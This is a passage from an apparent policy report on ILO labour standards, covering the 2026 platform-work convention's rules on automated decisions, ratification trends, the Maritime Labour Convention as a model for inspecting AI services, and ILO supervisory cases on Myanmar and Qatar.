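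The EU's complaint is good evidence of leverage, because it came from governments that wanted a different process and did not get it. But the workers could exercise this leverage only together with the employers. The workers also had help from governments. Human Rights Watch reports that most governments wanted stronger protections, while a few joined the employers in asking for more flexible rules. Nobody can say how much of the treaty the governments would have agreed on if unions had been only advisers.

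### The vote

The plenary adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. These figures count delegates, not countries. Of the 414 votes cast for or against, 98% were in favour. That total would have met the quorum even if all 748 possible delegates had attended.

The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the convention on gig workers. The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, rejected a prescriptive and binding convention for fast-changing parts of the economy, according to *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*, a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. China voted in favour, although it had questioned the ILO's right to regulate algorithms a year earlier.

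Accounts conflict over which governments abstained. Bot Populi, an online publication on digital policy, counts 14, including Australia and Japan, but Human Rights Watch lists Australia as a supporter and Dawn lists Japan as one. All three report that Britain abstained. The count of 14 governments can be consistent with the total of 36 abstentions, because 14 governments have 28 delegates and the remaining eight abstentions could have come from other delegates.

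The employers did not repeat their mass opposition of 2006, when 94 of them voted against a non-binding recommendation. This time no more than 44 delegates from all groups combined voted no or abstained, though others may have stayed away.

### What a worker can ask about an automated decision

Suppose an app closes a courier's account overnight. Under Article 13 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), the platform was required to tell her, before she started, that it used automated systems to monitor or evaluate her work or to make decisions about it, and how far those systems affected her working conditions and access to work. Her union has a right to the same information.

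After the closure, Article 15 entitles her to ask for a written explanation and a review. She could also ask for a review if the software withheld money due to her or ended her contract. The state must ensure that the platform has "appropriate human involvement" in the explanation and the reviews. Under Article 17, the state must also prohibit platforms from closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. She has these rights only if her country has ratified the Convention and put it into effect.

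Now suppose the app leaves her account open but lowers her ranking, so she gets the worst jobs. She can probably ask for an explanation, if the change is a "significant" decision that harms her access to work. She has no clear right to a review, because Article 15 limits reviews to unpaid money, suspended or closed accounts, and terminated contracts. Bot Populi points out that task allocation, pricing and performance scores may all fall outside the right to review, although they determine what many workers earn.

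The wording on human involvement is also loose. The European Union reads it as a principle of human review for decisions that severely affect workers. Bot Populi warns that a platform could satisfy it by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Both readings are possible because the Convention does not specify what the person must examine or whether they may overturn the decision.

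A more serious doubt is that Article 15 grants these rights "taking into account the classification of status in employment". Most platform workers are self-employed, according to the ILO's presentation, so a state might use the phrase to give them weaker rights than employees, or none. But the Convention defines platform workers to include people of any status, and a reading that excluded most of them would defeat much of the article's purpose.

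The employers failed to keep algorithmic management out of the treaty. Article 1 includes the use of automated decision-making in its definition of a digital labour platform. The words about national law and practice survived in the article on terms and conditions, and in similar form in the one on work expenses, but they do not appear in Articles 13 to 15.

### Secrecy, and the recommendation that ran out of time

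The employers' concern about commercial information is reflected in Article 24, which requires states to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information" when they implement the Convention. Article 13 requires platforms to disclose that they use automated systems and how far these affect work, but not what the systems are meant to achieve, which kinds of data they use or where humans take part. A platform that receives the courier's request could explain that her performance score was too low but refuse to reveal what went into the score, on the grounds that this is a trade secret.

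Article 24 leaves each state to decide how to reconcile secrecy with the right to an explanation, and does not put secrecy first. Derechos Digitales objects that the Convention sets no test for doing so, such as whether secrecy is necessary and proportionate in a given case. The group notes that Latin American courts have already had to rule on platforms' claims that their algorithms are trade secrets.

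Secrecy could also affect whether a worker counts as an employee. Under Article 9, states are to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and are paid. Courts usually look for signs of control by the company, and on a platform those signs may lie in the ratings, the pricing and the rules for assigning tasks. A platform that can keep these secret can withhold much of the evidence that it is an employer.

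Platforms could disclose some useful information without revealing any secrets. Bot Populi suggests publishing the rate at which they close accounts, how often a review reverses the software's decision, and whether the results differ between groups of workers. These figures, which the Convention does not require, would let a union spot a pattern that no single courier could see.

Most of the Convention's rights are for individuals. A union can learn that a platform uses a ranking system, but it has no right to be consulted before the platform introduces or changes one, and no right to an audit. States must consult unions and employers when putting the Convention into law, so unions have a voice in the general rules but not in the decision to deploy a particular system. Nothing in Articles 13 to 15 allows unions or the courier to suspend a system.

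Data protection weakened in the last stage of negotiations. The March 2026 draft would have limited processing of a worker's personal data strictly to what her job required. The final version allows processing for the "legitimate purpose" for which the platform collected the data, and forbids further uses incompatible with the Convention. This wording gives more freedom to a platform that defines its purposes broadly at the outset.

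The Conference then ran out of time to discuss the recommendation. The specific bans on processing sensitive data, which the Office had moved there from the convention, were therefore lost, at least for now. The draft recommendation also advised states to ensure, where appropriate, that workers could decline a task or disconnect from a platform without retaliation. ITF, the international transport workers' federation, reports that the Conference left the next steps to the Governing Body. The workers had given up detail in exchange for a shorter treaty that more governments could accept, and much of that detail was in the recommendation.

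### AI in factories

Convention No. 193 covers only platforms, but automated management is common elsewhere. A 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, discussed in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, found that 90% of American managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed. The Convention does not protect a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by the same sort of software as a platform courier's. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* argues that courts and legislators could still borrow its rules for such workers.

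The ILO has used a quicker but weaker method to address AI in one of these other sectors, manufacturing, which has almost 500 million workers. Representatives of governments, employers and unions from 54 countries adopted conclusions on 17 April 2026, at a five-day meeting. The ILO called them its first tripartite conclusions on AI in manufacturing. The conclusions recommend training, safe and decent working conditions, stronger dialogue between employers and workers, and policies that help companies gain from AI.

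The global union federation IndustriALL had asked for the meeting. According to its own account, *ILO adopts conclusions on artificial intelligence in the manufacturing industry*, the conclusions establish that employers must inform workers and consult them in a timely way when introducing AI systems likely to affect them. This goes further than Convention No. 193, which gives platform workers' unions information but no consultation. The conclusions also apply when a company is deciding whether and how to deploy a system.

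But the conclusions are not a treaty, so no state can ratify them, and a factory worker whose employer ignores them cannot bring a case under them. Employers may have found it easier to accept consultation for that reason. The Office is to follow up by collecting data, doing research and circulating examples of good practice, including collective agreements on AI. A union could use those examples in its own negotiations and might be able to turn the promise of consultation into a binding clause.

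The conclusions were due to go to the Governing Body in November 2026 for approval. Approval would allow the ILO to circulate them as agreed guidance but would not oblige any manufacturer to consult its workers.

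## Are ILO conventions ratified, and does ratification change anything?

The Conference can adopt a convention over the objections of many governments, but each government then decides whether to be bound by it. Once a convention is adopted, Article 19 of the ILO constitution requires every member state to put it before its competent authority, usually parliament, within a year of the end of the session, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. For Convention No. 193, on platform work, the deadlines are June and December 2027, and they apply even to the United States, which voted against it. A government may recommend that the authority take no action. It must also send its reports on conventions, whether or not it has ratified them, to the country's representative employers' and workers' organisations, as the Committee of Experts' 2026 general report explains.

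These organisations may also have a voice in the decision to ratify. Convention No. 144, on tripartite consultation, requires states that have ratified it to consult both groups periodically about unratified conventions. ITCILO's *Normative Webinar* (2025), slides from the ILO's training centre, gives Nepal and Pakistan as examples of countries whose governments took multi-year ratification plans to national tripartite bodies.

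Most conventions enter into force 12 months after two states have ratified them. Uruguay ratified Convention No. 190 on 12 June 2020 and Fiji on 25 June, so it took effect for both on 25 June 2021, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the elimination of violence and harassment*. For states that ratify later, it takes effect 12 months after their own ratification. No. 193 follows the same rule, according to the law firm Garrigues. No state appears to have ratified it as of early December 2026. If two states ratified it this month, it would take effect in December 2027, and only in those two states.

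A state that ratifies an ILO convention must accept the whole text. Many other treaties allow reservations, which let a state exclude or change a provision for itself. The ILO has long refused them, arguing that employers and workers also voted on the text and other governments cannot consent to changes on their behalf. A government that dislikes the right to have an account closure reviewed, for example, can't ratify No. 193 without accepting it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise* lists a Dutch "reservation" from 1951, but it only extends the convention to Suriname and other territories "without modification".

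Flexibility therefore has to be written into the convention itself, where all three groups can bargain over it. No. 158, on dismissal, lets states exclude some workers, such as those on probation or in casual jobs. Loose wording, such as the phrase about employment status in No. 193, can give states similar flexibility.

### Popular and neglected conventions

Ratification varies enormously from one convention to another:

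| Convention | Adopted | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| No. 182, worst forms of child labour | 1999 | 187, every member state |
| No. 87, freedom of association | 1948 | 158 |
| Maritime Labour Convention | 2006 | 112 |
| No. 190, violence and harassment | 2019 | 56 |
| No. 189, domestic workers | 2011 | 25 by about 2018, more since |

The figure for No. 87 comes from PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*, and the maritime figure from the Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika. The count for No. 190 is as of the end of April 2026.

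The ILO classes ten conventions as fundamental, covering freedom of association, forced labour, child labour, discrimination, and health and safety. When the list had only eight, Jakovleski and colleagues calculated that states had made over 91% of all possible ratifications. The two health and safety conventions, added in 2022, had far fewer ratifications. By November 2023, 80 states had ratified one and 62 the other.

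Most other conventions are called technical, and many have been ratified by few countries. Convention No. 158, which dates from 1982, requires employers to consult workers' representatives when they dismiss people for technological reasons, which would cover layoffs caused by AI. It has 37 ratifications, so about four in five member states are not bound by it.

States ratify ILO conventions slowly. The ILO's staff linked 32 ratifications, half of all those made between October 2024 and December 2025, to recommendations from its review of old standards. That implies about 64 ratifications in nearly 15 months, although each of the 187 states could still ratify dozens of conventions. Fourteen of the 32 were connected with replacing outdated conventions, so a large number of ratifications can include many commitments that the ILO no longer considers useful.

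Governments are still willing to join new ILO conventions, at least on some subjects. Nearly seven years after its adoption, No. 190 had more than twice as many ratifications as the 25 that No. 189 had at about the same age. Jakovleski and colleagues had taken the No. 189 figure as a sign that binding labour treaties were losing relevance.

### The United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, and neither country has ratified No. 87 or No. 190. Social Watch's *Ratifications of fundamental ILO Conventions* (2009) covered seven of the fundamental conventions, of which the United States had ratified only two, No. 105 on forced labour and No. 182. The United States has ratified no other fundamental convention since.

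China has ratified more of them, including those on discrimination and child labour and, in 2022, both conventions on forced labour. It has not ratified No. 87 or No. 98, on collective bargaining, which would oblige it to let workers organise outside the official union federation. This matters for any body modelled on the ILO, because a worker constituency needs unions that can choose their own representatives. The United States has not ratified No. 87 either, but its domestic law allows workers to form independent unions.

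*ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by the American employment law firm Littler, describes US ratification of No. 193 as unlikely under the current administration. China's vote for the Convention does not commit it to ratify. However, an American ride-hailing company with drivers in a country that ratifies would have to follow that country's law. Whether a developer's home country ratifies therefore matters less for deployment abroad than for earlier decisions, such as how the company trains a model.

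### Does tripartism itself put governments off?

Some critics blame tripartism for the low ratification of many conventions, a claim La Hovary traces to the legal scholar Anne Peters. This is plausible because the voting rules let employers and workers, when they agree, pass a treaty that most governments do not want. Jakovleski and colleagues add that in the 1990s worker representatives kept pressing for conventions even though ratification rates were falling, and that employers went along, at least implicitly. Michel Hansenne, then the ILO's Director-General, preferred to use non-binding recommendations more often.

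La Hovary replies that a convention's subject probably explains more. She quotes the labour lawyer Brian Langille, who describes the labour market as "a market in people, not commodities", and therefore especially contentious to regulate. The figures support her up to a point. The same institution, with the same voting rules, produced No. 182, which every member state has ratified, and No. 158, which has 37 ratifications, so tripartism alone cannot account for the difference. Governments can condemn child slavery more easily than they can accept limits on how every employer dismisses staff.

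But tripartism could still lower the average number of ratifications. If it reduced every convention's total by 20, the gaps between conventions would stay the same. Testing this would require a set of labour treaties on similar subjects that governments negotiated alone. The two explanations also overlap, because employers oppose conventions on some subjects more than others and may continue to oppose them when a parliament considers ratification.

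Tripartism can also help, as it did in shipping. According to Lloyd's List, the ILO consulted the shipowners' association and the transport workers' federation on which of its older maritime standards to keep. Responsible shipowners had reason to want common rules, since competitors could otherwise undercut them by treating crews badly. The resulting Maritime Labour Convention had broad support from governments, shipowners and seafarers before ratification began.

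Other countries' decisions also affect whether a state ratifies. Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of Labour Standards Conventions*, estimated the chance that a state that had not yet ratified a convention would do so in a given year, using data on four core conventions and 97 countries from 1950 to 1992. National income, openness to trade and education did not explain ratification, but the type of legal system did. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014), in *Why do States Commit to International Labor Standards*, studied core conventions from 1948 to 2009 and found that states tend to follow others in their region. Even a few early ratifications of No. 193 could therefore lead other countries in the same region to ratify, though both studies concern core conventions, and a treaty on gig work may spread differently.

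### Do workers' rights improve?

Samwer (2018) notes in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards* that Qatar had ratified five of the eight fundamental conventions when migrant workers preparing for its 2022 World Cup faced exploitative sponsorship rules and dangerous conditions. Practice also falls far short of commitments elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* reports that 131 countries restricted or banned strikes in 2025. Only 29 ILO members have not ratified No. 87, so about a hundred or more of those 131 must have ratified it. Some limits on strikes, for instance in emergency services, are compatible with the convention, so this is not a count of violations.

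Such cases do not show whether rights would have been worse without the treaties. Peksen and Blanton tried to measure the effect statistically in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (2017). Across seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011, they found that states that ratified tended to respect workers' rights less. They suggest that ratification might undercut the rights it is meant to protect. Samwer describes the proposed mechanism as "radical decoupling", in which a government joins a convention to improve its reputation and trade prospects, then neglects the standards at home.

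Selection bias makes the effect of ratification hard to measure. States choose whether to ratify, so those that do may already differ from the rest. Suppose we score workers' rights from 0 to 10. Country A, with a score of 8, ratifies because its law already complies, and country B, with a score of 4, does not. Neither country changes anything, but someone who simply compared their scores would attribute the four-point gap to the convention. Helfer, a legal scholar whose work Samwer cites, argues that states often ratify conventions that already fit their national law.

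The bias can also hide a convention's benefit when ratification coincides with a decline in a country's score. Suppose country C, with a score of 4, plans a crackdown on unions and ratifies to reassure its trading partners. Its score drops to 3, but without the convention it might have dropped to 2, because unions could not have appealed to the treaty.

Peksen and Blanton tried to deal with this by estimating two equations together, one for ratification and one for workers' rights. Their method allows some unmeasured influence, such as a government's concern for its image, to affect both, but it still relies on assumptions to separate that influence from the effect of the treaty. The direction of their finding is a good reason not to treat ratification as proof of better rights, but it is weaker evidence that ratification makes rights worse.

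The way researchers measure rights can add another distortion. Ratification brings regular reports and questions from the ILO, and may encourage unions to publicise abuses. A score based on published accounts of violations can then make a country appear to get worse because more of its abuses are reported.

Samwer's own study covered 132 countries over the same years and measured both labour law and actual practice. She asked whether the ILO did better after 1998, when it began to put more effort into promoting a short list of core principles. She found no overall improvement, but did find positive effects in transition countries, which are moving towards democracy. One possible reason is that the laws in these countries are not yet settled, and unions and opposition parties have enough freedom to use a treaty against their government. In a dictatorship they may lack that freedom, and in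 an established democracy the law may already meet the standard. This explanation is plausible, but when a researcher tests several groups of countries, one of them could also show a positive result by chance.

Comparing people within the same country would help isolate the effect of ratification. A convention that sets a minimum working age of 15, for example, should affect 14-year-olds more than 16-year-olds. If employment fell among the younger group after ratification but not among the older, a general economic boom would be a less likely explanation. Few conventions draw such a clear line, and no similar cutoff separates workers who benefit from freedom of association from those who do not.

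States may also copy a convention without ratifying it. If a country that never ratifies adopts maternity leave because the ILO has made it a norm, a comparison with ratifying countries will understate the convention's influence. Son (2023), in *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States*, examines this possibility for maternity protection in 160 countries. The data begin in 1883, decades before the ILO existed, so researchers can see how national laws were already changing. No states remain outside Convention No. 182, so this kind of comparison is no longer possible for it.

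### How a port can enforce a treaty against outsiders

The Maritime Labour Convention partly avoids the problem of states that do not ratify. It sets minimum standards for seafarers' pay, hours, accommodation and medical care. The state whose flag a ship flies has the main duty to enforce them, but a shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country and might choose one outside the treaty. Under Article V, ratifying states may inspect foreign ships in their ports and must treat ships from non-ratifying states no more favourably than ships from ratifying ones, which removes much of the advantage of registering outside the treaty.

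Dutch inspectors can check an American cargo ship at Rotterdam against the Convention because the Netherlands has ratified it, even though the United States has not. A ship from a ratifying state can normally show a maritime labour certificate, which inspectors accept as initial evidence that it complies. The American ship has no such certificate, so inspectors may look more closely at its cabins, wage records and hours of rest. If they find a clear danger to the crew, or serious or repeated breaches, they must keep the ship in port until the owner fixes the problem or the inspectors accept a plan to fix it.

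A complaint from a crew member, a union or anyone else with an interest in the ship's safety can justify a more detailed inspection. The union cannot detain the ship, but it can bring evidence to an official who can. This gives it a form of standing and a way to seek a halt to operations, both of which No. 193 leaves largely to national law.

The parties to the Convention account for over 96% of the world's shipping tonnage, and port inspection gives shipowners a reason to comply wherever they register. High coverage does not prove that crews are treated well, however. In *MLC at 20* (IMO, 2026), the International Maritime Organization and the ILO credit the Convention with concrete improvements for millions of seafarers, but list abandonment, fatigue, unpaid wages and denial of shore leave among the continuing problems. The two agencies are not neutral judges of the Convention's success,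 and they do not estimate how much it reduced these abuses.

### What would be the port for an AI service?

For an AI model on a foreign server, the nearest equivalent of a port inspection would be a check on the organisation deploying it. If an American company sells a European city a model for scoring benefit claims, for example, the city still has to put it into use, so inspectors could check the city. A state could forbid its public bodies and employers to use a system unless the supplier, wherever it was based, provided the same test results and records as a domestic supplier. Inspectors could suspend use of the system if the supplier refused, and claimants or unions could have the right to trigger an inspection.

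This would work less well for a chatbot that people use directly. The state could pressure app stores or payment companies, or block the service, but users can often get around a block. Inspectors would also need access to more than the local customer's office, because a city might hold the decisions about its claimants while the supplier kept the logs and the model.

AI services would also be harder to certify than ships. A maritime labour certificate can last up to five years, with an inspection in between, and a ship's cabins don't change quickly, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind an AI service in an afternoon. A useful AI certificate would have to apply to a particular version and lapse after any substantial change.

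Detaining a ship works partly because an idle ship costs its owner money every day. If a small country suspends an AI service, its own hospitals or employers may suffer more than the supplier, which can keep selling elsewhere. Port states have reduced a similar problem through regional agreements, under which they share inspection results and can ban persistent offenders from all their ports. Countries that buy AI services could do the same, so that a supplier that failed an inspection in one country would face checks in the others.

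The threshold for bringing such a treaty into force would also matter. The Maritime Labour Convention needed ratification by 30 states with at least 33% of world tonnage, so that it would cover a substantial part of the industry from the start. If an AI treaty used computing power in place of tonnage, the United States could have an effective veto. If it counted the people who use AI services, the countries that import those services could probably bring it into force without the United States or China.

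## How does the ILO find violations and press governments to end them?

The ILO learns of violations mainly from governments' own reports, and from unions and employers' organisations that add to those reports or contradict them. It relies on these sources because most ILO conventions don't provide for international inspections like those in which port inspectors board a ship and see the cabins. The ILO presses governments through written questions, published criticism and public hearings. Three times it has gone further and asked its members to reconsider their dealings with a country.

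### From a union's comments to a public hearing

Suppose a country has ratified Convention No. 111, on discrimination in employment, and its public employment service starts using software to rank jobseekers. The software gives women lower scores, so the service offers them fewer training places. The convention covers access to vocational training, so the country may be violating it.

The government has to report on No. 111 every three years because it is a fundamental convention. For most other conventions, the interval is six years. According to the Committee of Experts' 2026 general report, governments should send their reports between 1 June and 1 September. A routine report is short and covers new laws, court rulings, statistics and answers to the experts' earlier questions. A labour ministry might not think to mention a piece of software, or might not know how it treats women.

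A union that has heard from rejected jobseekers can supply the missing information in its own comments. It can give them to the government to forward or send them directly to the Office, which passes them to the government for a reply. The direct route prevents a government from holding the criticism back. Of the 856 comments on ratified conventions that the experts received for their latest session, 622 came directly.

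The union must also meet the 1 September deadline. If its comments arrive later and the government does not reply, the experts normally wait another year to consider them. They make exceptions when lives or basic human rights are at stake, or when delay would cause irreparable harm.

The Committee of Experts meets in November and December. For each group of conventions, one member drafts conclusions, which the full committee discusses and adopts by consensus. To protect their independence, the experts do not discuss individual cases with the government concerned.

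The experts can respond with a direct request or an observation. A direct request goes to the government and appears online, but not in the experts' annual report to the Conference. It usually deals with technical points or missing information. In the jobseekers' case, the experts might ask how the software calculates its scores and how many women and men received training. An observation deals with more serious or long-standing failures and appears in the annual report. The jobseekers' case would probably begin with a direct request, because the union would know the results of the ranking but not how the software produced them.

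The experts can ask for an early report if a problem is grave, persistent or urgent, or if the government has replied badly. In the worst cases they ask the government to give full details to the Conference the following June. At their December 2025 session they made this request about forced labour in Eritrea, the worst forms of child labour in Mali and freedom of association in Russia.

The Conference Committee, where governments, employers and workers sit together, hears only a small share of the cases. The employer and worker groups negotiate the list between themselves, so both must support a case or at least accept it. The experts later followed up 24 cases from the June 2025 session, compared with the 613 observations they issued at their own session that December.

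If the jobseekers' case made the list, a government representative would have to explain the software in public and answer questions from unions, employers and other governments. The committee would then adopt conclusions, in which it might ask the government to test the software for bias, send the results to the experts, or accept a visit from the Office's specialists. At the end of the year, the experts would check what the government had done.

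At the fastest, a union that wrote in August could hear its government questioned the following June. A direct request followed by a wait for the next regular report would take years longer. The employment service could keep using the software throughout, because neither committee can suspend its use.

Unions and employers can sometimes shorten the wait. If they raise a serious or persistent problem under a technical convention in a year when no report is due, the experts can warn the government that they will examine the matter at their next session, with or without a reply. This gives unions and employers a form of standing, because the government cannot postpone the examination by staying silent.

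### Late reports and busy unions

The experts asked for 1,913 reports for their December 2025 session and received 1,417, or 74%. Only 1,050 arrived by the 1 September deadline, or 55% of those requested, up from 42% the year before. More than 30 countries, including Canada and the United States, left all or most of the experts' earlier comments unanswered.

Some governments report late because they lack staff, rather than goodwill. In 2025 Syria cleared a decade's backlog of more than 40 reports with the Office's help. But a government with something to hide can gain time by sending nothing. Since 2017 the experts have therefore been able to issue an urgent appeal, which warns a government that they may review its compliance with a convention using whatever information they have. They have suspended these appeals for 2026 while the ILO prepares a new reporting system, except where a country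 owes its first report on a convention. Seven countries received such an appeal for first reports that were three years late. Evidence from a union is especially valuable in these cases because it may be all the experts have.

Employers' and workers' organisations sent 898 comments for the same session, compared with 786 a year earlier and 1,001 in 2014. Workers' organisations sent 744 and employers' organisations 154. These figures measure how active the organisations are, not how many violations occur. A country that imprisons union leaders may produce far fewer comments than one with free, well-staffed unions.

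Besides the 613 observations, the experts issued 1,025 direct requests. In 228 cases they read the report and had no further questions. The employer group has proposed abolishing direct requests. It sees the volume of comments as a sign that many governments ratify conventions without working out how to apply them. The worker group defends direct requests as an important part of the dialogue with governments. In a much larger dispute, employers have also challenged the experts' view that Convention No. 87 protects a right to strike.

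### What the experts count as progress

The experts keep a record of governments that act after receiving their comments. They express "satisfaction" when a government has resolved a specific point, for instance by changing a law or significantly changing its practice. They express "interest" in steps they expect to lead to further progress, such as a draft bill or talks with unions. At the December 2025 session they recorded 25 cases of satisfaction in 24 countries and 199 cases of interest in 114 countries.

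The experts have recorded 3,288 cases of satisfaction since 1964, an average of just over 50 a year, which is about twice the latest annual total. Governments may have become less responsive, but they also report less often because the ILO has lengthened the intervals between reports, so the experts have fewer chances to notice a change.

The experts may also record a case of satisfaction for one reform while criticising the same government under the same convention on another point. They don't test whether their comments caused the reform, and a government might have changed its law anyway under pressure from its own unions or courts. On the other hand, the count may leave out a ministry that drops a bad clause from a bill to avoid criticism in Geneva. The 3,288 cases are good evidence that governments often do what the experts ask, but much weaker evidence that the experts have leverage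 over them.

### Who can start a special procedure?

The regular system runs on a timetable. The ILO also has procedures that begin when somebody brings a case:

| Procedure | Who can start it | Must the state have ratified the convention? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (Article 24) | An employers' or workers' organisation | Yes | A tripartite committee's findings; publication of the case |
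| Complaint (Article 26) | A Conference delegate, another state that has ratified, or the Governing Body | Yes | A Commission of Inquiry |
| Committee on Freedom of Association | An employers' or workers' organisation, or a government | No | Recommendations to the government |
| Measures (Article 33) | The Governing Body, with a decision by the Conference | Follows an inquiry or a court ruling | A call for action by all ILO members |

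In a representation, an organisation claims that a state has failed to observe a convention it has ratified. The Governing Body normally gives the case to a committee of one government, one employer and one worker member. If the government's answer is unsatisfactory, the Governing Body can publish both the accusation and the answer.

Article 26 allows a single delegate to the Conference, from any country, to file a complaint against any state that has ratified the convention in question. The most serious outcome is a Commission of Inquiry, and the ILO has appointed only about 15. A commission usually has three independent members, who hear witnesses and try to visit the country. The government then has three months to say whether it accepts the commission's recommendations or wants to take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

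A delegate can file a complaint with the Governing Body but cannot force it to open an inquiry, and governments hold half the votes there. Complaints against Bangladesh and Guatemala had not led to a commission of inquiry by December 2025. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) includes a report by Bangladesh on its progress along an agreed road map. A road map can bring reforms sooner than an inquiry would, but it also lets a government gain time by making promises.

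Employers use these rights too. In 2015 a group of employer delegates filed the complaint that led to a Commission of Inquiry on Venezuela, where the government had been harassing the main business federation.

The Committee on Freedom of Association can examine a country that has ratified neither No. 87 nor No. 98, because freedom of association is a principle of the ILO constitution. Unions can therefore bring cases against the United States and China. The committee's case numbers, assigned in sequence, passed 3,000 more than ten years ago. The committee refers questions about legislation to the Committee of Experts if the country has ratified the relevant convention, as it recently did for Pakistan, Peru and Türkiye.

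The committee's cases can last more than a decade. According to the ILO's record of its findings, in June 2025 the committee published another interim report on two joined complaints against Colombia, the older of which dates from about 2010. The complainants range from the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), the largest global union body, to a Colombian food workers' union. One case doesn't show how long cases take on average, but the committee cannot force a government to carry out its recommendations.

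Article 33 is the last step. Just Style, a clothing trade publication, explains that the Governing Body can recommend measures to the Conference when a state disregards the findings of a Commission of Inquiry or a decision of the International Court of Justice. The Conference adopted such measures against Myanmar in 2000 and 2025 and against Belarus in 2023.

### Forced labour in Myanmar

Myanmar ratified Convention No. 29, on forced labour, in 1955. In June 1996, 25 worker delegates to the Conference complained under Article 26 that Myanmar's military government was forcing villagers to carry army supplies and build roads and railways. The Governing Body appointed a Commission of Inquiry the following year. The government refused to let the commissioners in, so they interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries and took testimony from about 250 witnesses in all. In 1998 they concluded that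 forced labour was widespread and systematic.

Union delegates from other countries had to start the case because no independent union could operate legally inside Myanmar. Other governments could have brought it but had not. Exiled unionists and human rights groups then helped supply evidence that Myanmar's government was trying to keep from the commissioners.

Myanmar's government did not carry out the commission's recommendations, and in 2000 the Conference used Article 33 for the first time. Its resolution, quoted by the online archive Burma Library, asked governments, employers and workers to review their relations with Myanmar so that the country could not use those relations to "perpetuate or extend" forced labour. Each member could choose its own measures.

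Trade pressure had begun earlier, in 1997, when the European Union withdrew Myanmar's preferential tariffs over forced labour after two union confederations complained under EU trade rules. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003. Both also objected to the army's treatment of the democratic opposition, so the effect of the ILO's findings is hard to separate from that of the wider campaign against the regime.

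Myanmar changed slowly. The military accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a procedure for forced labour complaints in 2007. A nominally civilian government took over in 2011, allowed unions to register, and repealed colonial-era laws that officials had used to demand labour from villagers. The Conference lifted most of its measures in 2012 and the rest in 2013. The ILO had no power over tariffs, but the EU relied on its assessment that the situation had improved when it restored Myanmar's tariff preferences in 2013.

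The army seized power again in February 2021. A second Commission of Inquiry reported in 2023, and the Conference invoked Article 33 on 5 June 2025. ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025), a statement by the regional union body, records that delegates adopted the resolution by consensus. This time the Conference also named kinds of support for the regime, including arms, jet fuel and funds, and asked companies to examine their investments and supply chains.

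The regime dismissed the resolution within two days. It called the resolution "politically motivated", according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025). Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reported the labour ministry's assurance that no business would suffer. The ministry had an obvious motive to say this, but it was right that the resolution imposed no penalty by itself.

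The Conference Committee discussed Myanmar again at a special sitting on 6 June 2026. There, IndustriALL (2026) called for sanctions, diplomatic isolation and an end to preferential trade agreements. The European Union demanded an end to forced labour and forced conscription, and repeated its commitment to the 2025 resolution. But on 24 November, nearly 18 months after the resolution, IndustriALL's *EU Myanmar trade* (2026) still called on the EU to withdraw Myanmar's trade benefits. Withdrawal would cut the regime's income, but it could also put garment workers out of work, so a government can support the ILO's findings and still hesitate over sanctions.

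Unions are still bringing new complaints to the ILO. *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta's tax and remittance demands* (Aung Naing, 2026) reports that the country's union confederation has challenged the junta's rule that migrants working abroad must send home 25% of their wages, as well as its system of identity certificates for them. Phyo Sandar Soe, a confederation official who sits on the ILO's Governing Body, said that the confederation filed the complaint during a Governing Body session and that a fuller discussion would follow in February 2027. The junta cannot take away her seat, because worker delegates elect the worker members.

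### Qatar before the World Cup

In 2010 Qatar won the right to host the 2022 men's football World Cup, and migrants did most of the building work. Under the sponsorship system, known as kafala, a worker's right to stay in the country depended on one employer, who could stop him from changing jobs or leaving Qatar. Migrants could not form unions, and Qatar had not ratified Convention No. 87 on freedom of association, so a case about forced labour was more promising.

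In January 2013, two global union federations, ITUC and the Building and Wood Workers' International, made an Article 24 representation about forced labour in Qatar (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Complaint against Qatar, 320th Governing Body Session (March 2014)*, 2014). In June 2014, delegates to the Conference went further and filed an Article 26 complaint under the conventions on forced labour and labour inspection.

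The Governing Body kept the complaint open for more than three years without appointing a commission. In March 2016 it gave Qatar a year to reform kafala and its labour laws before deciding whether to appoint one, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO decision on complaint concerning Qatar's non-observance of the Forced Labour*. A year later, it noted Qatar's steps to apply a new law on the entry, exit and residence of migrants, asked for more information, and postponed its decision until November (ILO, *Decision on the 14th item on the agenda*, 2017).

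The Governing Body closed the case on 8 November 2017. *ILO closes workers' complaint against World Cup host Qatar* (Nebehay, 2017) reports that the decision was unanimous and took 45 minutes, although the complaint concerned almost 2 million workers. Qatar had introduced new protections, promised more, and agreed to a three-year programme of technical cooperation, which the ILO (2017) announced with the closure.

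The most important reforms came after the ILO had dropped the threat of an inquiry. In 2018 Qatar ended the exit permit for most workers, so they no longer needed their employer's permission to leave the country. In 2020 it allowed workers to change jobs without their employer's consent, and in March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month for workers of every nationality. Employers still found ways around the new laws, and human rights groups continued to report unpaid wages and employers obstructing job changes.

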